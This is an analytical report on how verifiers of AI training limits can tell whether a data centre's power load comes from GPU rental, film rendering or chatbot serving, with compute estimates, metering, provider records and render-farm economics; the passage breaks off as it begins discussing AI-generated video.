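# GPU rental, film rendering and chatbot serving as explanations for large power loads

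## What a large power load shows and what it leaves open

Training a large AI model takes a great deal of electricity, and most developers use it in one place. The chips fill whole buildings, which need a substation, cooling equipment and a power supply big enough for a city. Power consumption is therefore an obvious starting point for checking whether someone is training a large model, for instance under a law that requires developers to report such training or an agreement between states to limit it.

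Power consumption alone does not show what a site's chips are doing. The company that runs the site (the operator) can say that it is renting them out, rendering a film or serving a chatbot's users. All three are real businesses, and all can use the same kind of chip. The site's declared use is whatever the operator says the chips are doing. The verifier is the outside party that has to decide whether to believe the declared use, and a tenant is a customer who rents chips at the site.

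### What the chips could be doing

An accelerator is a chip built for the parallel arithmetic that AI uses. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs). Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images, which is why film studios also own them.

A training run is the long computation that sets a model's weights, its internal numbers, through repeated small corrections. Its size is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single additions or multiplications. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) puts a recent frontier run at around 10^26 FLOP, which would take everyone on Earth about 400 million years at one operation per second each. Developers finish in months by spreading the work over thousands of accelerator chips. Each chip works out corrections from its own share of the data, and all the chips must combine their corrections before any can start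 the next step, so one slow link delays them all. A large run therefore needs thousands of chips working in step over fast links, and according to Brookings it needs them continuously for weeks or months.

Serving, or inference, means running a finished model to answer requests, without changing its weights. Each user's request is independent of the others, so a group of chips in a rack or a few racks can handle it alone. A render farm, a group of computers that calculates the frames of films, series or advertisements, needs even less communication between machines, because two hundred frames can go to two hundred machines that never exchange a result. A large training run relies on fast links between racks, so a site without them is a poor place for one, whatever the operator declares. But the presence of fast links doesn't show that a site is used for training, because a company that serves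 large models buys much the same racks as a company that trains them.

Unlike film rendering or chatbot serving, GPU rental describes a contract without identifying the computation, and the tenant may well be training a model. A neocloud is a company whose main business is renting out accelerators in its own or leased data centres. A GPU marketplace is a broker that rents out accelerators belonging to many owners, usually in small lots.

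### Who can see the load

An operator applying for a grid connection must state the site's peak demand, because the utility has to build for that peak. Once the site is connected, the utility also has meter readings. But as Maksimov points out in *Information Is Power*, operators in the United States do not break their figures down by function, so the utility cannot tell how much of the load is training and how much is serving. Power use during training does follow a pattern from second to second, but a monthly bill or an hourly reading averages it out. Operators disclose even less to the public. Maksimov cites a 2024 study of thirteen major AI data-centre operators, of which only Google published the electricity use of its AI hardware. In May 2026 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, the watchdog for the continent's grid, issued its highest level of alert over data-centre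 loads. Its first recommendation to grid companies was to collect detailed information about those loads.

Satellite images give an independent check on the size of a site. *Methodology*, from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, describes how analysts count the cooling units, measure the fans and use a statistical model to convert the result into megawatts (MW). This works because the electricity that goes into a computer comes out as heat. For a Google building in Omaha with seven cooling towers, the model gave 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly the capacity stated in a permit. But when the analysts mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, they got 1.5 gigawatts, far too high for a building of that size. Epoch AI thinks about 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. Standard Amazon buildings show no obvious fans,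 and sites below 100 MW are easy to miss.

An inspector inside the building can count accelerators, trace cables and read the meters on individual rows. These checks establish the amount of hardware far more accurately than any photograph, but the operator can switch the same hardware to a different workload overnight.

Colossus 1 is a data centre in Memphis that Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) built in 2024 and, according to Ostrovsky, used to train its Grok 4 model. In May 2026 the rival developer Anthropic agreed to take over all of its computing capacity. Anthropic said this would expand capacity for subscribers to its chatbot Claude (Oladimeji, 2026, *Anthropic to Tap Entire Colossus 1 AI Compute Cluster*). That sounds like serving, but the announcement doesn't rule out training on some of the chips. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) lists the site at 340 MW both before and after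 the handover, and analysts who examined the June satellite image found no major change since February. Without the announcement, someone viewing the site from above would have had no reason to suspect that its user had changed, or that its use might have.

At many large sites, the owner and the user are different. Epoch AI's table of large sites lists the neocloud CoreWeave as the owner of the Helios site and Microsoft as its user. The table lists no user for CoreWeave's site in Denton, Texas.

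A verifier also can't rely on how AI chips are used on average, because estimates of the share that goes to serving range from about a third to 90%. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that use was split roughly equally among training, experiments and serving. Brookings mentions estimates that give serving 80–90% of the computing. Bizo (2025), in *Gen AI power consumption surges higher faster*, expected training to keep the larger share for longer than analysts had thought, and called the split perhaps the greatest single uncertainty in projecting AI's energy use.

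### From megawatts to chips to FLOP

What a power figure does give is a ceiling on the training a site could do. The conversion has two steps:

chips = IT power ÷ power per chip

FLOP = chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds

IT power is the power for the computing equipment alone, without cooling or lighting. Utilisation is the share of the chips' capacity that a job really uses. (Occupancy is something else: the share of chips that somebody has rented or assigned to a job. A hall can have full occupancy and poor utilisation.)

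This example assumes 100 MW of IT power and the Nvidia H100, the standard accelerator of 2023 and 2024. Two calculations put an H100's power needs at about 1.4 kilowatts (kW), including its share of the server and the network. The first starts from the manufacturer's rating for a server with eight H100s. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024) gives that rating as 10.2 kW, or 1.28 kW per chip, and Epoch AI adds 14% for IT equipment outside the servers, for a total of 1.45 kW. The second uses Epoch AI's record of Colossus 1 for September 2024, which lists 100,000 H100s on 139 MW, or 1.39 kW each.

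At 1.4 kW, 100 MW runs about 71,000 chips. Each can do at most about 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another, so suppose they reach 40% of that peak. Ninety days is 7.8 million seconds. Then:

71,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP

The weakest assumption here is the number format. Epoch AI believes that most frontier runs now use 8-bit numbers, which double the H100's peak speed. At the same 40% of peak, the total would double to 4.4 × 10^26. Real runs rarely get the full doubling, because some of the arithmetic stays in 16 bits and the links between chips are no faster. The figures below use the 16-bit peak, so they may underestimate what a site can compute by up to a factor of two.

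Nvidia's newer GB300 processors can do about 50% more training than H100s on the same electricity. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) cites a stock-market filing by SpaceX, the parent company, that lists 110,000 of them (B300 chips, in Epoch AI's lists) with 220 MW of power, which Epoch AI takes to mean server power. That is 2.0 kW each, or 2.28 kW with the 14% added, so 100 MW runs only about 44,000 of them. But each does the work of roughly 2.5 H100s, so ninety days at 40% utilization come to 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP.

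The same amount of power provides less computing capacity with other chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts theHUAWEI site's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s for 170 MW, or 48,000 per 100 MW. With B300s, 100 MW provides the equivalent of about 111,000. A verifier who knows a site's power load but not its make of chip is therefore uncertain about its computing capacity by a factor of more than two, even if no one is trying to mislead them.

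### Contracted, installed and drawn power

In practice, "100 MW" can mean contracted, installed or drawn power, which the discussion so far has not distinguished. Contracted power is the most that the agreement with the utility allows. Installed power is what the equipment in the building would use if it all ran at its rated power. Drawn power is the power measured at the meter.

If the 100 MW is contracted capacity, part of it goes to cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI assumes that peak total power is 1.2 times the IT power at the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 times elsewhere, which leaves 71 to 83 MW for the computers. That is enough for 51,000 to 60,000 H100s, compared with 71,000 in the simple calculation that ignored overheads. The operator also may not have filled the building yet.

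If the 100 MW is instead a meter reading of the computers themselves, dividing it by the servers' rated power gives too few GPUs, because working servers draw less than their rating. Latif and colleagues measured one eight-GPU H100 server at Brookhaven National Laboratory. It drew a median of 7.9 kW while training a language model with its GPUs about 93% busy. Even a stress test designed to maximize the load reached only about 8.5 kW, against the rated 10.2 kW. At 7.9 kW per server, and with the same 14% for other equipment, a measured 100 MW corresponds to about 89,000 H100s. Using the rated power would miss nearly a fifth of them. These measurements cover a single server from a single vendor, and a large cluster also has idle and broken machines. Epoch AI estimates that average consumption across the sites it tracks is 60–80% of capacity.

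The Brookhaven measurements also show that a server's power draw is a poor guide to its task. The GPU-only stress test, which multiplies matrices but does no useful work, drew a median of 7.97 kW, and training the language model drew 7.92 kW. A low reading is just as ambiguous. The same server drew only 4.68 kW while training an image classifier on small batches of data, and 1.86 kW while idle. A hall at half its rated power may therefore be half empty, or full of chips training a model inefficiently.

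### Four sizes

The table uses four round figures for IT power, from a server room to the largest sites in the world. The last two columns assume B300 chips running at 40% of their 16-bit peak. The reference run is Grok 4, the largest run for which Epoch AI gives an estimate, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

| IT power | H100s | B300s | FLOP in 90 days | Time to match Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MW | 710 | 440 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 36 years |
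| 10 MW | 7,100 | 4,400 | 3.4 × 10^25 | 3.6 years |
| 100 MW | 71,000 | 44,000 | 3.4 × 10^26 | 4.3 months |
| 1 GW | 710,000 | 440,000 | 3.4 × 10^27 | 13 days |

Real sites come close to each of the larger sizes. A Globaia map based on Epoch AI's data lists a SpaceXAI site in Atlanta with about 11,000 H100s, which need about 15 MW at 1.4 kW each. Meta's site at Los Lunas, New Mexico, reached 118 MW and 53,100 B300s in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*. Among the largest sites, Epoch AI puts the Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, at 1,037 MW, and Colossus 2 in Memphis at 1,246 MW. For comparison, San Diego draws about 800 MW on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*.

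The largest training runs have grown since Grok 4 came out in July 2025. Epoch AI finds that the computing used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Extrapolating that growth puts the biggest runs of late 2026 near 5 × 10^27 FLOP. A run of that size would occupy a gigawatt of B300s for more than four months. On 100 MW it would take 3.6 years, and Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months stop being worthwhile. Under the same limit, a run of 10^26 FLOP needs roughly 10 MW of B300s, which would finish it in just under nine months. A site much smaller than that is unlikely to host such a run unless it gets more computing out of its chips than the 16-bit figures allow.

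These times assume that the whole site works on one run and that the run stays on one site, but neither has to be true. An operator can divide any large site among many jobs, and Anthropic, SpaceXAI and the coding company Cursor share Colossus 2. Ostrovsky also expects that developers could link several data centres by optical fibre to train one model. A 100 MW site might then hold a tenth of a run, and nobody could detect the run from a single meter.

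## Three views of what a commercial explanation is worth

A site's size doesn't show what it is used for, so a verifier needs further evidence. Researchers disagree about what evidence would be enough. Some would measure the site's power use closely enough to recognise training. Others would rely on the records companies already keep when they rent out chips. A third group thinks neither is enough and would make the operator prove what the chips did.

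Most of these researchers write about enforcing a law or treaty on large training runs, and they mention commercial explanations only in passing. But anyone who breaks such a rule has to explain the electricity use, and a real business is the obvious explanation.

### Meters that the operator doesn't control

An accelerator has built-in sensors that report its power, temperature and activity, but software under the operator's control reads those sensors, as Gargiulo and Kulp point out in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026). An operator could send the verifier invented readings, or old ones from a permitted job, and better analysis would not help. Gargiulo and Kulp instead clamped a current probe around a chip's power cable. A verifier could own such a probe and read it without using the operator's software.

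*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) makes the same case for a whole site. It argues that on-chip logs depend on the operator's hardware, and that interviews and tip-offs depend on the operator's staff. A power meter depends on neither, and a verifier can add one to an existing building and seal it against tampering.

The chips in a training run work in step, so their power rises while they compute and falls while they exchange results. This cycle, the training cadence, repeats about once a second. Serving has no shared cycle, because requests arrive and finish at different times and the software reshuffles them at every step. Gargiulo and Kulp found that the most recognisable moment on a single chip is when it applies corrections to the weights. The chip is then mostly moving data instead of calculating, and its power briefly dips. A chip that only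 serves never changes the weights, so it has no such moment.

Kimpson and colleagues accept that an operator can always disguise the cadence. But they argue that because the cadence comes from the way training works, an operator who distorts it must slow the chips down or train less efficiently. In small-scale tests, the disguises that worked best needed 93–267% more computing to produce an equally good model. If that held for a large run, a 100 MW site of B300s would need 8 to 16 months to match Grok 4, instead of about four. Most of that range exceeds Epoch AI's nine-month limit for worthwhile runs. The result may not hold at that scale, because the test model had only 30 million weights, a tiny fraction of the number in a frontier model. The operator also has to keep up the disguise for months while evidence accumulates. In simulations, a day of monitoring exposed 87% of the runs with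 the strongest disguise, though nearly all the rest would have escaped however long the verifier watched.

The evidence for whole sites is weak because all of it comes from simulated power readings. Gargiulo and Kulp measured real current, but only on a single Nvidia H200. The site-level method also detects a regular rhythm in power use, not training itself. Kimpson and colleagues point out that an honest company could set off the alarm by processing a large batch of requests in step, for instance to evaluate a model.

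GPU rental differs from the other explanations because tenants are free to train models, so signs of training at a rental site don't contradict the operator. The verifier still has to find out who the tenant is and how large the run is, and power readings don't identify the tenant.

### Records that providers already keep

A company that rents out chips has to know who its customers are and how much they use to bill them. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government build on this with a know-your-customer rule, like those banks already follow, requiring providers to establish and record who their customers are. Providers charge by the chip-hour, so they can convert a customer's bill into FLOP without seeing any code or data. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million H100-hours.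 A tenant can't easily hide that it bought those hours, though it can lie about what it used them for.

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, distinguish between how much computing a customer used and what kind of work it was. The amount is easier to establish. No single job can have used more computing than the customer rented in total, even if nobody knows what the job was. They also judge that customers would find it very hard or impossible to alter billing data.

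A provider could start to work out the kind of job from the order. A customer who asks for tens of thousands of chips on a fast network is more likely than most to be planning a large training run. Such a run keeps the chips steadily busy and exchanges little data with the internet, whereas a chatbot has to keep answering its users. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers and learned that they often already collect this sort of information to improve their services. Few customers rent enough chips to train a frontier model, so a provider could investigate those few thoroughly. It can also cut off a tenant who breaks the rules, which a manufacturer can't do with chips it has sold.

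A tenant could try to stay under a reporting limit by splitting a run among several providers. Heim and colleagues answer that each new generation of models takes roughly ten times as much computing as the last. Keeping a next-generation run under a limit set just above the current level would therefore take about ten providers or more, all with large clusters. With a limit of 10^26 FLOP, a run of 5 × 10^27, about the largest to expect in late 2026, would take fifty providers, but a run of 2 × 10^26 would take only three.

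Both papers concede that it is harder to establish what a customer uses computing for than how much it uses. Egan and Heim note that training and serving models can both take a lot of computing, and that some providers deliberately prevent themselves from seeing customers' data. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate might be too high if each mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

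Records are also much better evidence against a tenant than against the operator. Another company records a tenant's use, but an operator that trains its own model in its own building keeps the only record of it. While xAI was training Grok 4 at Colossus 1, only xAI would have had any usage records. Now that Anthropic is a customer there, the two companies' records should match. Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover internal use as well, but a duty to keep records doesn't make the record keeper independent or guarantee compliance. Egan and Heim note that American banks largely neglected their reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, when regulators weren't enforcing them. Reports rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston.

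### Proof of what the chips did

A verifier can't observe that a training run didn't happen. But if the operator can show what its chips were doing instead, there may be no room left for one. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out a detailed plan on these lines. (Chinchilla was a language model from the AI company DeepMind.)

Under the plan, software built into each chip copies the weights in its memory at random moments and stores a fingerprint of them, a short code that practically no other set of weights would produce. The operator keeps a transcript of every training run, with the data, settings and intermediate weights, and must later produce one that leads to the fingerprinted weights. Governments also track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody can train on chips the verifier doesn't know about.

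Inspectors then examine a random sample of chips for fingerprints and signs of tampering. The sample can be surprisingly small. Suppose an operator has 100,000 H100s, or about 140 MW, and the limit on a training run is 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP. A fingerprint from before the run reaches the limit proves nothing, because the operator could have stopped there. Shavit therefore considers runs of at least twice the limit and counts only the second half. If that half takes a year, it occupies at least 4,030 chips, or 4% of the total. If a chip stores a fingerprint every ten days on average, the probability that it stores at least one in a month is 1 − e^(−3), or 95%. So:

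chance that one inspected chip exposes the run = 0.0403 × 0.95 ≈ 0.038

chance that 60 inspected chips all miss it = (1 − 0.038)^60 ≈ 0.10

Five inspections a month would catch the run with 90% probability.

However, Shavit knows of no straightforward way to tell whether a chip is training a neural network or doing unrelated work that the rules exempt, such as climate modelling. Some chips would have to go without the logging software, and the plan's guarantee would cover only the others. An operator that says its chips render films is in effect asking for that exemption. Chatbot serving is easier to check, because a model in service also has its weights in memory and the verifier could match them to a declared model. The weights should stay the same between fingerprints until the operator updates the model.

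Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assume that the cheater may be a state with large resources. They think it would probably be difficult to classify chips by their power use against such an opponent. Instead, they would have each data centre keep a register of its chips' computations. The verifier would re-run a sample of these on computers that both sides trust, and the operator would then have to show that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. This is demanding at a large site. In nine months, 100 MW of B300s can do about 10^27 FLOP, so the operator would have to account for 90% of the chip-hours to rule out a hidden run of 10^26 FLOP. At a gigawatt site, it would have to account for 99%.

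Scher and Thiergart also suggest changing the hardware to fit the declared use. A group of 128 chips could have fast links inside the group but an outside connection only fast enough for text. It could serve a chatbot but couldn't efficiently join a large training run. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the operator's code. An operator who only serves chatbots would lose little by agreeing, provided its models fit on such groups. Many of their other proposals need years of research, and they say computers that both sides trust would be hard to build. In the meantime, they say, physical inspections can often replace the missing technology.

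*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two checks. The first is that declared uses are what the operator says they are and follow the rules. The second is that there are no undeclared uses, in either known or hidden data centres. A commercial explanation can pass the first check and fail the second. For example, an operator could serve a real chatbot on half of its chips and train a model on the other half, and the chatbot would still pass every inspection.

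Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Each could in principle be sufficient on its own if states built it fully, and with all six in place, the others would make up for any that failed.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip logs traces of its activity for confidential analysis | Hard to secure; states may have to replace older chips |
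| Network taps | Separate devices copy the traffic between chips and compare it with the declared use | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analogue sensors | Trusted computers re-run samples of the declared work, and power meters help to check that the total adds up | Unsolved technical problems; needs separate trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
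| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Depends on how well accomplices can lie |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather information from people, computers and communications | Adversarial, and hard for third parties to check |

The last three need relatively little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until research has made substantial progress.

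### Combining the methods

Some researchers have contributed to work behind more than one of these views. Baker worked on both the six-layer scheme and the favourable study of site-level meters, Kulp on the scheme and the chip-level probe, and Heim on the scheme and both proposals for provider records.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), by the same team as the favourable meter study, reports a discouraging result. It examines how much computing took place, whatever its kind. The energy an operation takes depends on the number format, the data and the chip's settings, so the same electricity can power very different amounts of work. In the worst case on Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100, the energy total couldn't rule out hidden work larger than the machine's whole capacity in the declared number format. Under several further conditions,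 including a re-run of the declared work, the upper limit on hidden work fell to about 6% of capacity.

The two results are compatible. A rhythm in the power draw may reveal training without showing how much of it there is, and an energy total sets a useful limit only once somebody has checked the declared work. The analogue-sensor layer in the six-layer scheme uses meters to estimate that total, so it would have to rely heavily on the re-runs.

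*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) combines a meter with a declaration of the work being run. The verifier first records, under supervision, the current that each kind of declared work draws, then investigates anything that looks different, whether or not it looks like training. On one H200, this method flagged at least 99.9% of training samples, disguised or not. The method depends on complete and honest recordings, and an alarm shows only that the chip did something other than the declared work. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which gives inspectors a reason to investigate but doesn't establish a violation.

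The method looks promising for an operator who serves a few models of its own. It would work poorly for a rental company, because tenants can bring new software at any time and the company may not know what they are running.

### Where they part

Some of the disagreement would disappear with better facts about how large each of these businesses can be. If no film studio could keep 100 MW of chips busy, a verifier could reject film rendering as an explanation for a load that size without a probe, an invoice or a transcript, and none of these researchers would have reason to object.

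It is also unclear whether serving can be separated from training. Supporters of meters need the two to differ physically, and supporters of records need them to differ in what customers order and how they use it. But in some training methods, a model generates many answers and then learns from them, so generating answers makes up a large part of the training run. An operator could call that part serving, which would describe the computation correctly but misstate its purpose.

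The usefulness of meter readings depends on whether results from simulations and single chips carry over to a real building, where honest work may have its own power patterns and a training run may occupy only a fraction of the chips. Records are more useful when someone else holds a copy, because an operator can alter its own books more easily than the contracts and payment records in its customers' files.

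## How much power film rendering can explain

Film rendering is the easiest of the three explanations to check because the industry is small and its work suits different machines from those that train large AI models.

### How a render farm works

Rendering turns a description of a scene's shapes, materials and lights into a picture. Most effects-heavy films use path tracing, in which the software follows rays of light as they bounce around the scene to work out what colour reaches the camera at each pixel. A few rays per pixel give a grainy picture, so the software either follows many more or removes the grain afterwards, which is called denoising.

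A 90-minute film at 24 frames a second has about 130,000 frames. Scheduling software queues them by shot and deadline and sends each one to the next free machine. Most shots go through the queue many times. Wētā FX, the New Zealand studio behind the effects in the *Avatar* films, averages around 500 versions of a shot, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Avatar*.

The machines exchange very little data with one another, but they read a great deal from storage, because each needs the models and textures for its frame. For the first *Avatar*, in 2009, a cluster of 12 storage servers fed thousands of machines from over 500 terabytes of data, according to ITPro Today's *Avatar, Hollywood and the Data Center*. The third film, *Fire and Ash*, filled 140,000 terabytes and added up to 250 terabytes a day, according to befores & afters' *Powering a VFX Oscar winner* (2026). Even 250 terabytes a day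 averages only 2.9 gigabytes a second for the whole production, while a single H100 can exchange 900 gigabytes a second with the other chips in its server.

Physics simulations are a partial exception. Studios simulate fire, water and cloth before they render them, often on the same farm. Wētā spread its largest simulations, such as a 300-metre fire tornado, over several machines that had to exchange results. A farm may therefore have fast links between some of its servers, but the studio has no reason to connect all of them that way.

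### Which chips render films

Pixar's farm runs on ordinary server processors (CPUs) from the chipmaker AMD, according to AMD's *From Independent Artist to Production Scale* (2026). Wētā also used AMD's CPUs for *Fire and Ash*. AMD published the Pixar account and sponsored the Wētā one, which casts more doubt on claims about speed than on which chips the studios used. Film rendering stayed on CPUs mainly because GPUs had too little memory for the scenes in a feature film, according to Pixar's *The Evolution of RenderMan*.

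In November 2025 Pixar released a version of its RenderMan software that can use CPUs and GPUs together for final frames, and *Toy Story 5* is the studio's first feature rendered this way. Thacker (2025) reports that Pixar plans to phase out the older, CPU-only renderer. As other studios follow, a render farm full of GPUs will become less suspicious, so a verifier needs to know which GPU models it contains.

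GPUs for graphics have ray-tracing units that work out which surface a ray hits. Nvidia left these out of the A100, along with display connectors and a video encoder (Nvidia, 2020). The H100 has no ray-tracing units either, and Nvidia states that only 2 of its 66 processing clusters can run graphics programs. AMD removed all fixed-function graphics hardware except video decoding from its Instinct accelerators. AMD says this freed space and power for more computing units. In 2026 AMD still calls the design behind its newest Instinct chips a dedicated compute architecture.

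The B200 and B300 are little better suited to film rendering. Nvidia's *Technical Requirements* compares the company's chips on their support for six advanced features of its own renderer. The B200 and B300 support two, both of which clean up an image after ray tracing. The RTX PRO 6000, a graphics chip of the same generation, supports all six.

An AI accelerator can still render, because its general-purpose circuits can do the same calculations more slowly. Nvidia lets customers run its renderer on such chips but doesn't guarantee support. Its robot simulator, which also traces rays, doesn't support the A100 or H100, according to Nvidia's *Isaac Sim Requirements*. Someone who rendered films on H100s would also be paying for a lot of idle hardware. An H100 can do about 1,000 trillion operations a second in its matrix units, which exist for AI, but only 60 trillion in the ordinary 32-bit arithmetic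 that path tracing mostly uses.

The operator's best excuse for rendering films on AI accelerators is memory. AMD's MI355X has 288 gigabytes, according to AMD, and a very complex scene might need that much. The excuse doesn't work for the H100, which has 80 gigabytes, while the RTX PRO 6000 has 96 and fourth-generation ray-tracing units, according to Akamai's *RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition*.

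If an inspector finds only H100s or B300s, rendering is very unlikely to explain the power load, whatever its size. A hall of RTX PRO 6000s would fit rendering much better, although Nvidia also sells that chip for AI. Each card connects to its server at 128 gigabytes a second, a seventh of the speed of the H100's links, so the hall would be poorly suited to a very large training run.

### How large real farms are

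Studios publish machine counts and computing hours more readily than megawatts. We can convert these figures to power by assuming 10 watts per CPU core, including a share of the memory, storage and network. This should be more than recent machines use, because AMD rates a 96-core server chip at 360 watts, or under 4 watts per core. Each core runs two threads (streams of instructions), so the assumption works out to 5 watts per thread.

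An AMD executive told a conference panel that Pixar's *Elemental* needed 153,000 CPU cores, the trade publication CRN reported in *Pixar's 'Elemental' Film Required Over 150,000 AMD CPU Cores, Exec Says* (2024). At 10 watts each, those cores would draw about 1.5 MW.

The second *Avatar* film, *The Way of Water*, is the largest case. Wētā rendered close to 3.3 billion thread-hours for it, according to The Spinoff's *Like seeing the first images from the moon*, which also describes an eight-month rush in which the studio produced nearly three times its usual annual output. Suppose that all the rendering happened in those eight months, or 5,840 hours:

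3.3 billion thread-hours × 5 W = 16.5 GWh

16.5 GWh ÷ 5,840 hours = 2.8 MW

*Fire and Ash* took 1.25 billion hours to render, which could be either core-hours or thread-hours. Even if they are core-hours, the film needed about 12.5 GWh, or an average of 1.4 MW over a year. Power needs have not grown much since the first *Avatar*, which used more than 4,300 servers, according to Scientific American's *Reality Bytes*. If each server drew 400 watts, a plausible figure for 2009, together they needed 1.7 MW.

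The published hours may leave out some discarded versions, so the film estimates could be too low. The *Elemental* estimate doesn't have this problem, because the same cores render drafts and final frames. Some studios are also larger than Pixar. VFX Voice's *Entering 2026, VFX/Animation Industry Balances Uncertainty and Opportunity* lists DNEG, Industrial Light & Magic (ILM) and Framestore among the five biggest by headcount. But a farm five times the size of the one used for *Elemental* would still draw less than 8 MW.

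GPUs should reduce the power needed for a given film. On one *Toy Story 5* sequence, Pixar's new renderer ran up to twice as fast as the old one on CPUs alone and up to four times as fast with GPUs added. Studios could use up the gain by making more elaborate pictures, but they don't always. One of the supervisors of *Avatar: Fire and Ash* told The Art of VFX that the film had more characters and simulations than *The Way of Water* but needed fewer computing hours.

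Cloud rendering moves some of this load to other companies' sites. Wētā's own data centre couldn't handle *The Way of Water*, so the studio rented machines from Amazon. A cloud site might therefore carry a film's peak load of a megawatt or two, along with the loads of many other customers. Freelance artists add very little. During a 2025 Pixar competition, 22 artists used a free cloud service for 569 projects, which took 66 days of computing in total. If that means 66 days on a 1 kW server, a 100 MW site would use as much energy in under a minute. Some networks send frames to graphics cards in their members' homes and offices, but their load is spread over many electricity meters, so it can't explain a large load at one site.

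### What the industry could pay

An operator could reply that its site serves many studios at once. The industry's revenue limits how far that reply can go.

If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, a year's rent on the 71,000 chips that 100 MW can power is $1.24 billion, or $12.4 million per megawatt. An operator that owns its chips doesn't pay this rent, but it gives up what it could earn by renting them out.

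Estimates of the industry's revenue vary widely. Knowledge Sourcing Intelligence's *Visual Effects (VFX) Market* forecasts $13.2 billion for 2026, while Expert Market Research gives $40.2 billion for 2025, on a definition that includes gaming. Both companies sell market reports, and neither number deserves much trust, but the lower one looks more realistic. UK Screen Alliance's *The VFX and Animation World Atlas reveals global growth* (2025) describes a survey of 120,000 visual-effects and animation professionals at 2,450 studios. Revenue per person would be $110,000 on the lower estimate and $335,000 on the higher, and the higher figure is hard to believe for an industry with a large workforce in India.

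| IT power | Films like *The Way of Water* per year | Rent per year | Share of industry revenue, low estimate | Share, high estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MW | 0.5 | $12 million | 0.1% | 0.03% |
| 10 MW | 5 | $124 million | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 100 MW | 53 | $1.24 billion | 9% | 3% |
| 1 GW | 530 | $12.4 billion | 94% | 31% |

AnimationXpress' *FICCI EY Report 2026* (2026) puts the revenue of India's whole visual-effects segment at 48 billion rupees, a little over $500 million. Renting 100 MW of accelerators for a year would cost more than twice that amount.

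Studios can't spend all their revenue on computing, because they have to pay their artists. Suppose they spend a tenth of it on rendering, and one site wins a tenth of that business. Then:

largest site = revenue × 0.1 × 0.1 ÷ $12.4 million per MW

This gives 11 MW on the lower revenue estimate and 32 MW on the higher. Both one-tenth shares are assumed rather than taken from industry accounts, but with 2,450 studios in the market, a tenth of the world's rendering is a lot for one building.

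Above about 30 MW, film rendering fails as an explanation on cost alone. A 100 MW site would need nearly all of the industry's rendering budget on the lower estimate, or about a third on the higher. The explanation is already weak above 10 MW, where the operator would need customers with several films on the scale of *The Way of Water* every year.

These limits matter because 10 MW of B300s could also complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in roughly nine months, and 30 MW could do it in about three. Between those sizes, the verifier can't tell from cost whether the site is a render farm, and has to look at the chips and the work they are doing.

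### Evidence against a rendering claim

| Finding | Why it counts against rendering | Possible innocent reason |
|---|---|---|
| Only AI accelerators | They lack hardware for tracing rays | Some scenes need their large memory |
| Fast links between all servers | Frames don't depend on one another | None for rendering; simulations need only a few linked machines |
| No licences for rendering software | Outside customers expect standard software | The studio wrote its own, or uses free software |
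| No contracts with studios | Somebody has to order the work | The operator makes its own films |
| No delivered frames | Pictures are the product | The film is unfinished or cancelled |
| Flat load for months | Work should peak before deadlines | Many films keep the queue full |

Load shape is the weakest of these. A busy render farm's load can look flat for months, at least on hourly readings. HP, which supplied the first *Avatar* data centre, said the centre ran full time and often at full capacity. A load that never changes as films start and finish is more suspicious, particularly if the operator names only one or two customers.

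Contracts are better evidence because studios hold copies. Film companies also inspect their suppliers' security because they worry about leaks. An Amazon employee who used to work in visual effects told TVBEurope that they had been through many such audits, and that Amazon works with organisations including the Trusted Partner Network. A farm that handles unreleased films for major studios should be able to produce an audit report and name someone at the studio who asked for it.

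Delivered frames are the best evidence, because a verifier can compare them with the electricity the site used. Farms record how long each shot takes to render. Wētā FX's *Our work on Avatar* reports that the longest shot in *The Way of Water* took 13.6 million thread-hours. At 5 watts per thread, that is 68 MWh, which a 100 MW site uses in 41 minutes. Such a site would have to render about 35 shots needing that much computation every day to account for its electricity. A verifier could ask for a random sample of the scene files and render some frames again. An operator with only a few real films could not show enough frames to account for the power.

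### AI-generated video

An operator with a hall full of B300s could more plausibly claim to be generating film footage with AI video models than rendering it. Film-makers can now use such models instead of rendering, and the models run well on the same accelerators that train AI. They don't trace rays, so the B300's lack of ray-tracing units isn't evidence against the claim.

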